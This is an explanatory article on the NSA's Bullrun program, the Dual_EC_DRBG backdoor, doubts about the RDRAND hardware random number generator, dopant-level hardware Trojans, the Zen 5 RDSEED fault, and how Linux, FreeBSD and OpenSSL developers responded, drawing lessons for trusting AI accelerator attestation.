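# Open source distrust of hardware cryptography after Bullrun, and what it suggests for trusting AI accelerators and their attestation

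## The Bullrun disclosures and the hardware in question

Bullrun is the code name of a classified program that the US signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), ran to defeat the encryption that protects internet traffic. Three news organisations disclosed the program on 5 September 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The program included placing backdoors in commercial products and published standards. A backdoor is a weakness deliberately hidden in a product so that whoever knows of it can exploit it.

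Some of the products were chips. After the disclosures, open source projects such as the operating systems Linux and FreeBSD reconsidered how much to rely on the random number generators inside processors, and some limited that reliance. The chips that train AI models now raise a similar question of trust. Several proposals for checking how much computing went into a model rely on signed reports from the chip itself, and the value of the signature depends on the manufacturer. The 2013 reports do not cover AI chips, so applying their lessons to those chips is an inference.

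### What the newspapers reported

The New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica worked from a shared set of more than 50,000 documents, most of them about GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Their joint account, *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, by Ball, Borger and colleagues, traces the effort to the failure of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip to which the US government would always have held a key. The government proposed the chip in the 1990s and gave it up after a public fight. From 2000 the NSA spent billions of dollars pursuing the same goal in secret. It broke codes with custom-built computers, obtained keys, hacked the machines at either end of a conversation, and sought to influence companies and standards bodies.

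GCHQ ran a parallel program, Edgehill. Its first aim was to decode traffic certified by three large internet companies and 30 types of virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted links that businesses use. GCHQ hoped to reach 15 companies and 300 VPNs by 2015, according to the Guardian's account, *Revealed* (Ball, Borger and Greenwald, 2013).

The work with industry had its own line in the US intelligence budget, called SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling. The leaked budget pages, *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), list a request of $254.9 million for fiscal year 2013, down from $275.4 million in 2012 and $298.6 million in 2011. The NSA described the purpose as engaging US and foreign technology companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage their commercial products' designs". The changes would make a system exploitable by someone who knew about them in advance, while its security would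 remain intact for "the consumer and other adversaries".

The uses of the money included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems, influencing standards for public key cryptography, and exploiting "foreign trusted computing platforms and technologies". Public key cryptography uses a published key and a secret partner key. In trusted computing, hardware provides evidence of a machine's state, and AI chips' reports about themselves developed from this approach. The quoted phrase is the closest the budget pages come to discussing such reports, and the pages give no platform, vendor or result.

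The reporting on chips was more definite, though still thin. Ball and colleagues wrote that by 2013 the project had found ways into some of the encryption chips that businesses and governments use, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by secretly exploiting existing flaws. These methods have very different implications for a manufacturer, and the published documents do not show which was used. The newspapers also blacked out the identity of the chips. ianG (2013), in *Which encryption chips are compromised?*, copied the budget line to a cryptography mailing list. It said the NSA planned to "complete enabling" for certain encryption chips in VPN and web encryption devices. The blacked-out text was about 15 letters long.

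The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-visited* (2016) restored the missing words, "the two leading", which name no company. The Intercept found hints in the phrase but no definitive proof of which chips it meant. A few days earlier, in the mailing-list thread *Juniper & Dual_EC_DRBG*, Jacob Appelbaum, who had published from the Snowden archive, had alleged that the chip vendor Cavium appeared repeatedly in that archive and that VPNs using its chips would prove to be "SIGINT enabled". This remains an allegation. The budget line's wording suggests specialised chips in network equipment and gives no particular reason to think it refers to the random number generator in an ordinary processor.

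In another hardware case, a single unnamed source familiar with the request told the New York Times that an American manufacturer had agreed to put a backdoor into new computer hardware before shipping it to a foreign intelligence target. If the account is right, the vendor was willing to alter one customer's order, which is a narrower compromise than a flaw in every unit sold.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not dispute the reporting. It replied that the intelligence services would not be doing their job if they did not try to counter their adversaries' encryption, and it complained that the stories gave those adversaries a road map. A few months earlier, Snowden had told Guardian readers that properly implemented strong cryptography could be relied on, and that the NSA often got around it through the computers at each end.

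### Dual_EC_DRBG and its constants

The best documented case concerns a 2006 standard. The newspapers reported that two Microsoft cryptographers had found a weakness in it in 2007, and cited NSA memos that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. According to one memo, the NSA had eventually become "the sole editor". The description fits Dual_EC_DRBG, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, which was one of four generators in a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

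Cryptography needs numbers that an attacker cannot guess, especially for keys. A computer usually gathers a small amount of physical randomness and stretches it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The algorithm is deterministic (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015, *Dual EC*), so anyone who learns its internal state can compute every number it will produce from then on. Normal internet protocols send some of its outputs in the open, so a sound generator's outputs must reveal nothing about its state.

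Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on an elliptic curve, which is a set of solutions to an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. This multiplication is easy to compute, but on a well-chosen curve, no known computer can recover the number from the starting point and the result. Finding that number is called the discrete logarithm problem.

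The standard fixed two points, P and Q. At each step the generator derives a secret number r from its state. It publishes most of the information in rQ as output and uses rP to form its next state. Because of the way such curves work, there is always some number e for which

eQ = P.

Anyone who knows e can multiply the output point by e to get e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, which is the next state. Anyone else would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find e. But whoever produced Q could have chosen e first and calculated Q from it. The algorithm's code is the same either way, so only evidence of how Q was generated could show whether this had happened.

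Shumow and Ferguson presented this in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They tested it with constants they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state in every trial. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door, and they did not know whether the designer held the secret number. They suggested generating a fresh random Q for each use.

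Evidence about the origin of Q came out later. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST had asked Don Johnson, who presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. He wrote that Q could instead have been generated so that no one had such a private key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and barred him from discussing it publicly. According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for the ban on discussion.

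Cryptographers also complained that the generator was thousands of times slower than its alternatives and that its output was measurably biased. By the end of 2007 most of them considered it dead. NIST kept it, and wrote to the security expert Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. In 2013 it turned out that dozens of commercial software libraries included the generator. One of them, RSA Security's BSAFE, used it by default. Reuters reported that December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in the deal that set this default.

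NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG as soon as the news reports appeared in September 2013, and on 21 April 2014 it issued a draft of the standard without it. NIST (2014) cited its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It made the removal final in 2015 (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015). Outside experts who reviewed the episode for NIST blamed its lack of in-house expertise in some areas of cryptography and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*.

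The evidence that the NSA planted a backdoor is strong but incomplete. The mathematics proves that a backdoor was possible, and the emails and Kelsey's later statements establish that the NSA supplied the constants and resisted a safer way of generating them. The newspapers interpreted classified memos to mean that the agency did this to keep the key, which is also the most likely explanation for the other evidence. Nobody outside the agency has produced the number e for the standard's Q.

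### A suspicion that someone could test

After 2013, people re-examined other cryptography that the NSA or American vendors had supplied without fully explaining it. One target of suspicion was RDRAND, the instruction software uses to get random numbers from an Intel or AMD processor. No public evidence shows a backdoor in RDRAND. Critics argued that the NSA had the opportunity to add one, because outsiders cannot inspect the circuit and the agency was known to approach chipmakers.

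The NIST elliptic curves drew suspicion on similar grounds, and there the question now has an answer. NIST published the curves in 2000 for digital signatures, and they help to secure much of the web. Each has the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime number. Nearly every value of b should give a secure curve, as Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, but in principle someone could engineer a weak one. To guard against this, the designers derived b from a "seed" by way of a hash function, a calculation that nobody knows how to run backwards. The safeguard was incomplete. The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and an agency that knew of a secret class of weak curves could have tried seed after seed until it hit one.

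The only account of their origin was an old recollection by Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who died in 2023. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that he remembered hashing a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could find a sentence that worked, and in October 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

In October 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic gave the problem to an internal research version of its model, Claude, without mentioning the joke sentence. The model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from drand48, a non-cryptographic random number function, started from the computer's clock. For P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, the clock was at 01:52:34 UTC on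 16 August 1997, and the program accepted the 1,842nd candidate it tried. Valsorda independently rewrote the procedure, confirmed the result and paid the bounty, according to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026).

This seriously weakens the backdoor theory, because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Daniel Bernstein, who designed a competing curve, and Tanja Lange gave the most concrete version of the theory in 2017. They described how trying 2⁷⁰ seeds might have been enough to find a curve in a hypothetical weak class. If the agency could have picked any of the roughly 2²⁶ seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it would have had about 2³⁰ choices, roughly a trillionth of the number Bernstein and Lange described. Valsorda concludes that this rules out both their technique and any backdoor that only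 the NSA could use.

The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing, though a bug is one possibility. The allowance for 16 candidates is more than enough to cover this difference. Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, accepting Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes's argument that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that decades of public research had missed. The suspicion lasted so long largely because the agency had given no reasons. It ended with a calculation that anyone can repeat, since the seeds are fixed, public numbers.

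### The hardware

Chips offer fewer such checks. A hardware random number generator is a circuit that turns physical noise into unpredictable bits, usually with cryptographic processing afterward. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable the output is to an attacker. A key with 128 bits of entropy takes about 2¹²⁸ guesses to exhaust. On Intel and AMD processors, software reads the built-in generator through the RDRAND instruction and a companion instruction, RDSEED, meant for seeding other generators.

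The same processors have instructions that speed up AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is the most common cipher for bulk data. An AES instruction must return one correct result for a given key and input, so a program can check it against a slower calculation in software. A program can't check random numbers this way because they have no correct result. The concern with both the AES circuit and the random number generator is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip during its design or manufacture.

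An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Recent accelerators also contain security hardware, including a root of trust, which holds a secret key and on which all the chip's other security claims depend. The chip can use this key to sign an attestation, a report on its identity and the software it has loaded. Cloud companies use attestation for confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a customer's code and data from the machine's operator and attests that it is doing so.

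People who work on AI governance are interested in attestation because of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute roughly indicates what a model can do, and regulators can set a numerical threshold for it. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A treaty between rival states could set a ceiling on training compute.

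Such a rule depends on an honest count, but the developer does the counting and may have reason to report a low figure. A finished model contains no reliable record of the operations used to train it, and a data centre's electricity bill does not show how much power went to training. Inspectors could ask for code and logs, but those are trade secrets and, between governments, possibly state secrets. Signed reports from the chips might give a verifier, the party that checks the claim, some evidence without exposing the model. However, the prover, the party that makes the claim, would operate the chips in its own building. The verifier would have to trust that the chips resist tampering there and that their manufacturer has not built in a way to make a false report look genuine.

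## Why a chip's random numbers cannot be checked from outside

A number from RDRAND passes through two stages of encryption before a program receives it. Testing these numbers therefore mostly tests the encryption, and shows almost nothing about the physical randomness underneath or whether there is any.

Intel introduced the instruction in 2012 with its Ivy Bridge processors. The fullest public account of the circuit is a review that Intel commissioned, *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (Hamburg, Kocher and Marson, 2012). The review was based on Intel's documentation, talks with its developers and data that Intel had collected on pre-production chips. The reviewers had no Ivy Bridge chips of their own.

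### From the noise to the register

The randomness starts in a latch, a small circuit that settles into either 0 or 1. The circuit repeatedly returns to the balance point between the two states, and thermal noise in the silicon tips it one way or the other. After each bit, a feedback mechanism moves a little electric charge to make the opposite result slightly more likely, which keeps the latch near its balance point. The latch produces about three billion bits a second.

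These raw bits are visibly imperfect. In the data Hamburg and colleagues examined, the frequencies of ones and zeros typically differed by about 12 percentage points, and in one chip by almost 25. Some chips also showed "ringing", in which a pattern of two or three bits was slightly more likely to recur. Even so, the most pessimistic estimate for the worst chip was above the half a bit of entropy per raw bit that the later stages need.

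The chip then groups the raw bits into blocks of 256 and counts how often six short patterns occur in each. For example, a healthy block must contain between 110 and 164 ones. About 1% of perfectly random blocks fail. The check is meant to catch a source that is stuck or repeating a simple pattern, and it does not measure entropy. In one configuration, which Intel did not use in the first chips, many blocks passed even when the source was stuck at 1 for 96% of the time. Software could not have caught this fault either, because Intel disables access to the raw bits on the chips it sells.

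The next stage, conditioning, condenses many flawed bits into fewer good ones. The chip runs the blocks through AES in a mode called CBC-MAC, which chains encryptions together so that every input bit affects the result. The AES key for this step is fixed, public and identical in all chips, because the step is meant to concentrate entropy, not hide anything. In the current design, 512 raw bits become 128 conditioned ones, according to Intel (2025).

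The conditioned bits seed a deterministic generator, which uses AES a second time. Half of the seed goes into a secret key K and half into a counter V. Each 128-bit block of output is

r = AES(K, V),

and the counter goes up by one each time. Fresh conditioned bits regularly change K and V, under light load before every block and in any case after 512 blocks.

The output waits in a buffer until a program executes RDRAND. Microcode, the processor's own low-level program, then copies up to 64 bits into a register, a small storage slot that programs use directly, and sets a one-bit signal called the carry flag to 1. If no random number is available, it sets both the register and the flag to 0. On Ivy Bridge, RDRAND therefore never returns a 64-bit zero as a valid random number, a bias that Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* describes as generally small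 enough to ignore. RDSEED draws its output from a point closer to the noise source. AMD describes a similar design for its own processors, in which 16 ring oscillators supply the noise, followed by an AES conditioner and an AES generator.

Hamburg and colleagues judged Intel's generator robust, with a wide margin of safety. They also noted that any such design has a drawback, because its processing hides defects in the noise source from the user. They advised combining the generator with a computer's other sources of randomness, so that nothing depends on a single source.

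### A counter under a secret key

Theodore Ts'o, who then maintained the Linux kernel's random number code, gave the best-known illustration of the problem in 2012, the year before the Bullrun reports. In *random*, the message accompanying a change to the kernel's code, he imagined an RDRAND that returned "an increasing counter encrypted by an AES key known to the NSA".

Between reseeds, an honest generator outputs AES(K, V), AES(K, V + 1), AES(K, V + 2) and so on, where K and V come from noise and nobody knows them. Ts'o's imaginary chip outputs AES(K\*, c), AES(K\*, c + 1), AES(K\*, c + 2), where the agency chose K\* and c is an ordinary counter that might have started at zero. Someone who holds K\* can decrypt one block, read the counter and calculate the next block, but the numbers are unpredictable to everyone else, as with Dual_EC_DRBG.

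Statistical tests look for regularities, such as too many ones or overly long runs of identical bits. Cryptographers designed AES so that nobody without the key can find such regularities in its output with any feasible amount of computing, even when the inputs are as orderly as 1, 2, 3. A practical test that identified the rigged chip would therefore break AES, and no such attack is known. Even establishing that the numbers came from AES applied to a counter would not expose the rigged chip, because according to Intel's documentation the honest chip generates its numbers that way too. Ts'o called the output of the two versions "statistically indistinguishable".

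In principle, a tester could use repeated blocks to distinguish an honest generator from one that runs AES under a single key. With a single key, AES never turns two different counter values into the same 128-bit block, whereas an honest generator keeps changing its key and would eventually repeat a block by chance. But the tester would need around 2⁶⁴ blocks to expect a repeat. At the generator's maximum speed, which Intel gives as 800 megabytes a second, collecting them would take almost 12,000 years.

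The tests that people run in practice are far weaker. Hamburg and colleagues ran NIST's standard suite on the finished output to look for glaring flaws, and it passed easily, as they expected. They noted that no feasible test of a generator's output can confirm that it is random. An earlier mathematical analysis had concluded that RDSEED's output is in theory distinguishable from perfectly uniform bits, but the tests reported in *Statistical testing of random number generators and their improvement using randomness extraction* (2024) did not detect the difference. Statistical tests can also raise false alarms. Truly uniform data have about an 80% chance of failing at least one part of the NIST suite, so requiring a generator to pass every part would reject most good ones.

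Access to the raw bits would help somewhat, because a tester could compare their bias and ringing with a physical model of the latch, and a counterfeit would have to imitate those imperfections. But the raw bits would still come from the suspect chip, and a manufacturer willing to fake the final output could fake them too. Exposing them could also weaken the generator's security. Intel avoids conventional test ports on the generator for that reason, so the chip tests itself. At start-up it runs known inputs through the deterministic stages and compares the results with stored answers. The noise source has no correct output to compare against, so it gets only statistical checks. The user has to rely on the chip's own report of whether it passed.

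Ts'o thought it unlikely that the US government had paid Intel to add a backdoor, but he pointed out that Intel could not prove it had not added one. To be certain, someone would have to reverse-engineer the chip under an electron microscope and disassemble its microcode. He concluded that the kernel should mix RDRAND's output with other sources and never depend on it alone.

### Results that software can recompute

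The AES instructions in the same processors are much easier to check, because any other computer can recompute their results. The user can choose a machine from a different manufacturer or a software routine that avoids the suspect circuit. Debian's source archive includes an example of the software approach in rngd, a tool that supplies random numbers to the operating system. Its RDRAND module can perform its AES step with a general software library instead of the processor's AES instructions.

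Ordinary use also provides checks at no extra cost. If one computer encrypts a message incorrectly, a correctly working computer at the other end will fail to decrypt it. For anything that nobody else decrypts, a user can recompute a sample. If a share p of the results is wrong and the errors fall at random, n checks miss all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one result in a million is wrong, three million checks would miss the problem about 5% of the time. Sampling works less well against a deliberate Trojan, because its designer could make it act only on rare inputs that the sample is unlikely to include. Recomputing every result would catch those cases too, but then the fast circuit saves no time.

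A random number generator cannot allow this kind of check without defeating its purpose. Its second AES stage is as deterministic as the AES instruction, so anyone who knew K and V could recompute every block, but could also predict every block. K and V must therefore stay secret, and the user has to take the output on trust.

Recomputing a chip's results in software can show that they are correct, but not that the chip kept the key secret. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), using part of an AES circuit designed to keep its power consumption from revealing the key. In simulation, their altered circuit returned the correct result for every input, but its power consumption revealed the key to someone who knew about the change. It resisted the common power-measurement attacks they tried as well as the original did.

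The same distinction probably applies to an AI accelerator's attestation, though this is an inference from the processor case. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check that the signature on a report is valid, but a valid signature does not show that the signing key exists only inside the chip.

### Trojans below the wiring

Becker and colleagues mainly targeted the generator itself. They took a design based on Intel's published descriptions and changed the dopants in some of its transistors. Dopants are impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The change added no transistors or wires, so the altered circuit matched the original on every layer that inspectors usually photograph.

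The change made most of the generator's secret state constant. The altered generator still returned 128-bit numbers, but with only 32 bits of entropy for someone who knew the constants. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer trying a billion a second would exhaust in just over four seconds. The altered circuit passed the start-up self-test in Intel's design and the whole NIST suite. The researchers could have left more entropy or less, and noted that leaving more would make the change even harder to detect.

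The result concerns a design, not any processor on sale. As of August 2013, Becker and colleagues knew of no hardware Trojan found in real use, and they thought the hardest part of inserting one would probably be learning the chip's layout and test procedure. But they thought a factory could make the change, because some manufacturers already alter dopants in a similar way to hide their designs from copyists. Researchers have since tried to strengthen the built-in self-test (BIST), for example in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015).

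*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that inspectors can see dopants, which Becker and colleagues had assumed a year earlier was not possible in practice. Under an electron microscope, different kinds of doping leave different amounts of charge on a chip's surface, which appear as lighter and darker spots. The team polished a test chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors and could tell all four possible doping combinations apart.

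The obstacle was that imaging that layer took up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a layer of wiring. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a single AES circuit needed 77 pictures at the lower magnification. With 16 times as many, the higher magnification would need about 1,200. Their chip was made on a 180-nanometre process, much coarser than the 22-nanometre process that Intel used for Ivy Bridge.

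Twelve years on, inspecting a whole chip this way remains impractical. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) expect uniform dopant-sensitive imaging of an entire chip to be "extremely costly". They studied ordinary electron-microscope images of four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Designers build such chips from libraries of standard cells, small circuits that each perform one logical operation. In all four libraries, the team found pairs of cells that looked the same in the images but did different things, usually exact opposites. The 28-nanometre library had the most pairs. Using only such look-alikes, the team designed, but did not manufacture, a version of an open source processor core that skipped its own privilege checks, a change the images would not have revealed.

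Some of their results help inspectors. Their comparison method detected every swapped cell that earlier researchers had planted in the same data, and designers can leave out the look-alike cells with negligible overhead.

Even if imaging became cheap, high-resolution inspection would still normally destroy the chip, so it would give direct evidence only about samples. A buyer who received specially altered units, as in the shipment that the New York Times's source described, would have to destroy one of them. Comparing the images with the chip's design also reveals only changes made after the design was finished. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is trustworthy and that somebody tampered with it on the way to the factory or once it was there. If the vendor built in the backdoor, as in Ts'o's example, the chip would match its design. The inspector would have to work out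 what the circuit does, and then examine the microcode as well.

### The Zen 5 fault

On 16 October 2025, Gregory Price, a Linux kernel contributor, reported that RDSEED, an instruction that reads from the hardware random number generator, sometimes returned zero on AMD's Zen 5 processors while setting the carry flag to 1, which signals success. On a heavily loaded machine, this happened in more than 10% of the reads that the chip marked as successful. In *x86/amd*, a patch posted to the kernel's mailing list, he proposed disabling the instruction on the affected chips (Price, 2025).

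AMD confirmed the fault in a security bulletin on 23 October (AMD-SB-7055, CVE-2025-62626) and rated its severity as high. Programs can ask RDSEED for 16, 32 or 64 bits, and AMD said the 64-bit form was not affected. It noted that the fault was first reported on the public mailing list rather than through AMD's disclosure process. AMD suggested that, until new microcode arrived, users switch to the 64-bit form, hide RDSEED from software, or treat a zero as a failure and try again. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains the kernel's random number generator, publicly questioned the last suggestion.

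AMD released microcode for its main server processors on 28 October, and firmware for most desktop, laptop and embedded models followed in November and December. Linux developers merged their own fix on 28 October as well. The change, *x86/CPU/AMD* (Price, 2025), makes the kernel check the microcode version and hide RDSEED if the microcode is too old. The kernel cannot hide only the faulty forms of RDSEED, so it hides the working 64-bit form too.

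This stopped some users of CachyOS, a version of Linux, from starting their graphical desktop, because CachyOS had compiled its software specifically for Zen 5 and the programs required RDSEED. A CachyOS developer asked for an exemption for consumer chips. Thomas Gleixner, a senior kernel developer, refused because an exemption would have left any cryptography that relied on the broken forms of RDSEED exposed.

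The operating systems' own generators were largely unaffected. Before AMD had established which forms of the RDSEED instruction were at fault, Donenfeld worked out a worst case in which RDSEED was the kernel's only source of entropy. The kernel would read 768 bits at start-up, and he estimated that if 10% of the reads failed, 688 bits would remain, about 2.7 times what it needed. On 64-bit systems, the kernel turned out to use only the sound form of the instruction. The code that FreeBSD's developers checked in their own system also used only that form.

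The fault was easy to notice, and nobody has suggested that it was deliberate. A working RDSEED returns zero about once in 65,536 16-bit reads and about once in 4.3 billion 32-bit reads. The fault pushed the rate above one in ten, which is thousands of times too high for 16-bit reads and hundreds of millions of times too high for 32-bit reads. Zero is also the value that the instruction normally returns on failure, and no later encryption stage disguised it.

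Other reported failures were just as obvious. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) reports that Linux added a basic check of hardware random numbers in 2019, after some AMD systems stopped returning random values after waking from sleep. In *x86/rdrand* (March 2025), Paulyshka described an older AMD chip whose RDRAND worked but whose RDSEED returned FF, which is all ones.

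The same zeros could also have weakened RDRAND without being detected. Its deterministic generator draws on the same noise source as RDSEED, and Donenfeld worried that the fault might have put runs of zeros into the generator's key. AES would then have turned a partly predictable key into output that looked random, and "we probably wouldn't notice", he wrote. In the discussion of Price's second patch, he asked AMD, whose engineers could trace the cause inside the chip, whether RDRAND was affected. Borislav Petkov of AMD replied that, as far as he knew, it was not. Donenfeld accepted the answer, though nobody outside AMD could have confirmed it from RDRAND's output.

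Unlike someone who makes a mistake, someone planting a backdoor can choose where it goes. The obvious choice is behind the AES stage, where Becker and colleagues put theirs. The known failures are therefore a skewed sample, because nobody tried to hide them. Nobody has found a backdoor in RDRAND in more than a decade of use, but that is only weak evidence that there is none.

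## What Linux, FreeBSD and others changed, and what they later changed back

Linux stopped returning RDRAND's output directly in July 2012, fourteen months before the Bullrun reports. FreeBSD, the encryption library OpenSSL and the anonymity network Tor made similar changes in the months after the reports. Most of this software kept using the hardware, but as one of several sources of randomness. From 2018, Linux distributions relied more on the hardware again during startup, and the kernel's developers made that the default in 2022.

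### Linux in 2012

The kernel, the core of an operating system, has a random number generator. It collects unpredictable input, such as the exact timing of signals from devices, in a store called the entropy pool. It then derives random numbers from the pool. Programs read these numbers from two special files, /dev/random and /dev/urandom. The kernel's own code gets them by calling the function get_random_bytes.

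H. Peter Anvin, an Intel engineer, wrote the patch that let the Linux kernel use RDRAND. In the version that Greg Kroah-Hartman (2012) sent out for an older kernel, get_random_bytes could take its numbers directly from the processor. Anvin did not extend this to /dev/random and /dev/urandom, the two files from which programs read random numbers.

On 5 July 2012 Ts'o posted a patch that ended the direct use. It made get_random_bytes draw only on the pool, with the hardware's numbers as one of the pool's inputs. A new function, get_random_bytes_arch, still let kernel code read the hardware's numbers directly if it needed the speed and its developers were willing to trust the manufacturer.

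Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, objected 23 minutes later. He wrote that get_random_bytes was "broken" if it did not use the hardware where it existed. Ts'o replied the same afternoon that the kernel was using the hardware, "just not using it to the exclusion of anything else". He committed the change on 15 July.

Ts'o worried that a rigged chip could produce its output by encrypting a counter under a key known to the NSA. He also thought the kernel would lose little by being cautious. Many computers had no hardware generator, so kernel code could not count on having a fast one, and most code that needed speed already had its own generator and used get_random_bytes only to seed it. He concluded that the kernel would get almost all of the hardware's benefit without the liability.

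### Mixing

Mixing means combining several sources so that the result stays unpredictable if at least one of them is. Suppose the pool holds a value x with 128 bits that an attacker cannot predict, and the processor adds a 256-bit number r. The attacker has rigged the processor and knows r completely. The kernel computes

k = H(x, r),

where H is a hash function with a 256-bit result. To find k, the attacker still has to try the possible values of x. There are 2¹²⁸ of them, exactly as many as if the processor had contributed nothing, so the result has 128 bits of entropy. If the processor is honest, r adds entropy of its own, and k can have up to 256 bits.

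Donenfeld, who took over from Ts'o, later wrote that developers had first argued over whether to use RDRAND at all, and had added switches to turn it off. He wrote that a well-designed generator can use the values without harm even if they are malicious, so the question became whether to count them as good randomness.

The calculation assumes that whoever rigged r did not know x. A processor handles every value that passes through the kernel, so a rigged one could in principle choose r to suit x. A hash function limits what this could achieve, because forcing k to a chosen value would mean running the hash backwards. Simpler methods, such as XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns a 1 wherever they differ, give no such protection. Linux still used XOR at this step when the Bullrun reports appeared.

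### The petition

Within days of the reports, Kyle Condon, from the UK, started a Change.org petition under the headline "Linux: A NSA Approved Partner", asking the Linux developers to remove RDRAND from /dev/random. It closed with five signatures, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linus Says No Backdoor in Linux*.

Torvalds answered the petition against RDRAND on 9 September 2013. Most of his *Decision Maker Response* was abuse, but he also argued that RDRAND was one of many inputs to the pool, so even a version with an NSA backdoor would improve the numbers that came out (Torvalds, 2013). This is right for every attacker except the NSA, which could predict the output of a rigged RDRAND, so that output would add no entropy against it.

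Ts'o wrote publicly that he was glad he had resisted pressure from Intel engineers to make /dev/random rely only on RDRAND. Schneier (2013) quoted the remark in *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips*, a week after Torvalds's reply. Schneier had long been wary of Intel's advice to use the hardware's output directly, without a strong software generator behind it. He had no idea whether the NSA had persuaded Intel to rig the circuit, and he called the suspicion a conspiracy theory, but he was no longer willing to dismiss such theories.

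Despite Torvalds's tone, the developers changed the code. On 22 September, Ts'o (2013) proposed mixing in the processor's random number earlier, so that the kernel hashed it before producing any output. He wrote that the hash would mitigate any hardware defects, "either accidentally or maliciously introduced". In a further change, he used the processor's random number as the starting value of the hash. He presented this as a way to calm people who feared a backdoor spread across the whole processor, a fear he did not share.

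### FreeBSD

Torvalds's defence would not have worked for FreeBSD, which passed the hardware generator's output, on machines that had one, directly to programs that read /dev/random. Its developers had relied on Intel's documentation, which they took to mean that RDRAND's output needed no further processing. Steven Chamberlain (2014), writing on a Debian mailing list, quoted their original explanation and called it "ironic".

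FreeBSD's developers decided to change this at a meeting in Malta in September 2013. The security group agreed that FreeBSD 10 would feed RDRAND and Padlock, the equivalent in processors from the Taiwanese-owned company VIA, into Yarrow, a software generator that combines several sources. Programs could still read the hardware generators directly, "but we cannot trust them any more", according to FreeBSD's *EuroBSDcon 2013 Developer Summit Special Status Report* (2013). The Register's *FreeBSD abandoning hardware randomness* later noted that the decision had attracted no attention at the time. Its headline overstated the change, because the hardware would still contribute.

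Yarrow also needed good input from other sources, and the group found that some of the existing input was poor. A start-up script had been feeding mostly static data into /dev/random and treating it as entropy, and a bug, by then fixed, had fed in large numbers of zeros from the network code. Pawel Jakub Dawidek had a patch that timed how long each device took to attach during start-up. It yielded about 4 good bits per device, so a machine would need 32 devices to collect 128 bits.

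On 14 January 2014, FreeBSD published an erratum, EN-14:01, that turned the hardware generators off by default in all versions before 10.0-BETA1. Administrators could turn them back on with a setting. In */dev/random should not make direct usage of hardware RNG* (2014), FreeBSD explained that someone who controlled the hardware could predict the output of /dev/random and might recover encryption keys, but it did not allege that anyone had such control.

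Chamberlain welcomed the caution, although he had no reason to think VIA had taken part in Bullrun. FreeBSD had already been running the VIA generator's output through an extra AES step, which he considered a sensible precaution against defects, but he pointed out that the step ran on the same chip.

### OpenSSL and Tor

Fixing the kernel did not help programs that bypassed it. In October 2013 Ts'o mentioned on a cryptography mailing list that OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption, did not seem to be reading the kernel's random numbers on his Debian machine. *OpenSSL not using /dev/random* (Harris, 2013) quotes another list member, Patrick Pelletier, who suggested a cause. OpenSSL had plug-in modules, called engines, for special hardware, and its RDRAND engine completely replaced the library's own generator.

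A researcher using the name coderman described the problem in detail on 14 December, in *RDRAND used directly when default engines loaded* (2013). Programmers often loaded all of OpenSSL's built-in engines to speed up AES. On a processor with RDRAND, this also made RDRAND the program's only source of random numbers, so programmers could change where their keys came from without knowing it. coderman cited FreeBSD's decision and advised people to rebuild OpenSSL without the RDRAND engine.

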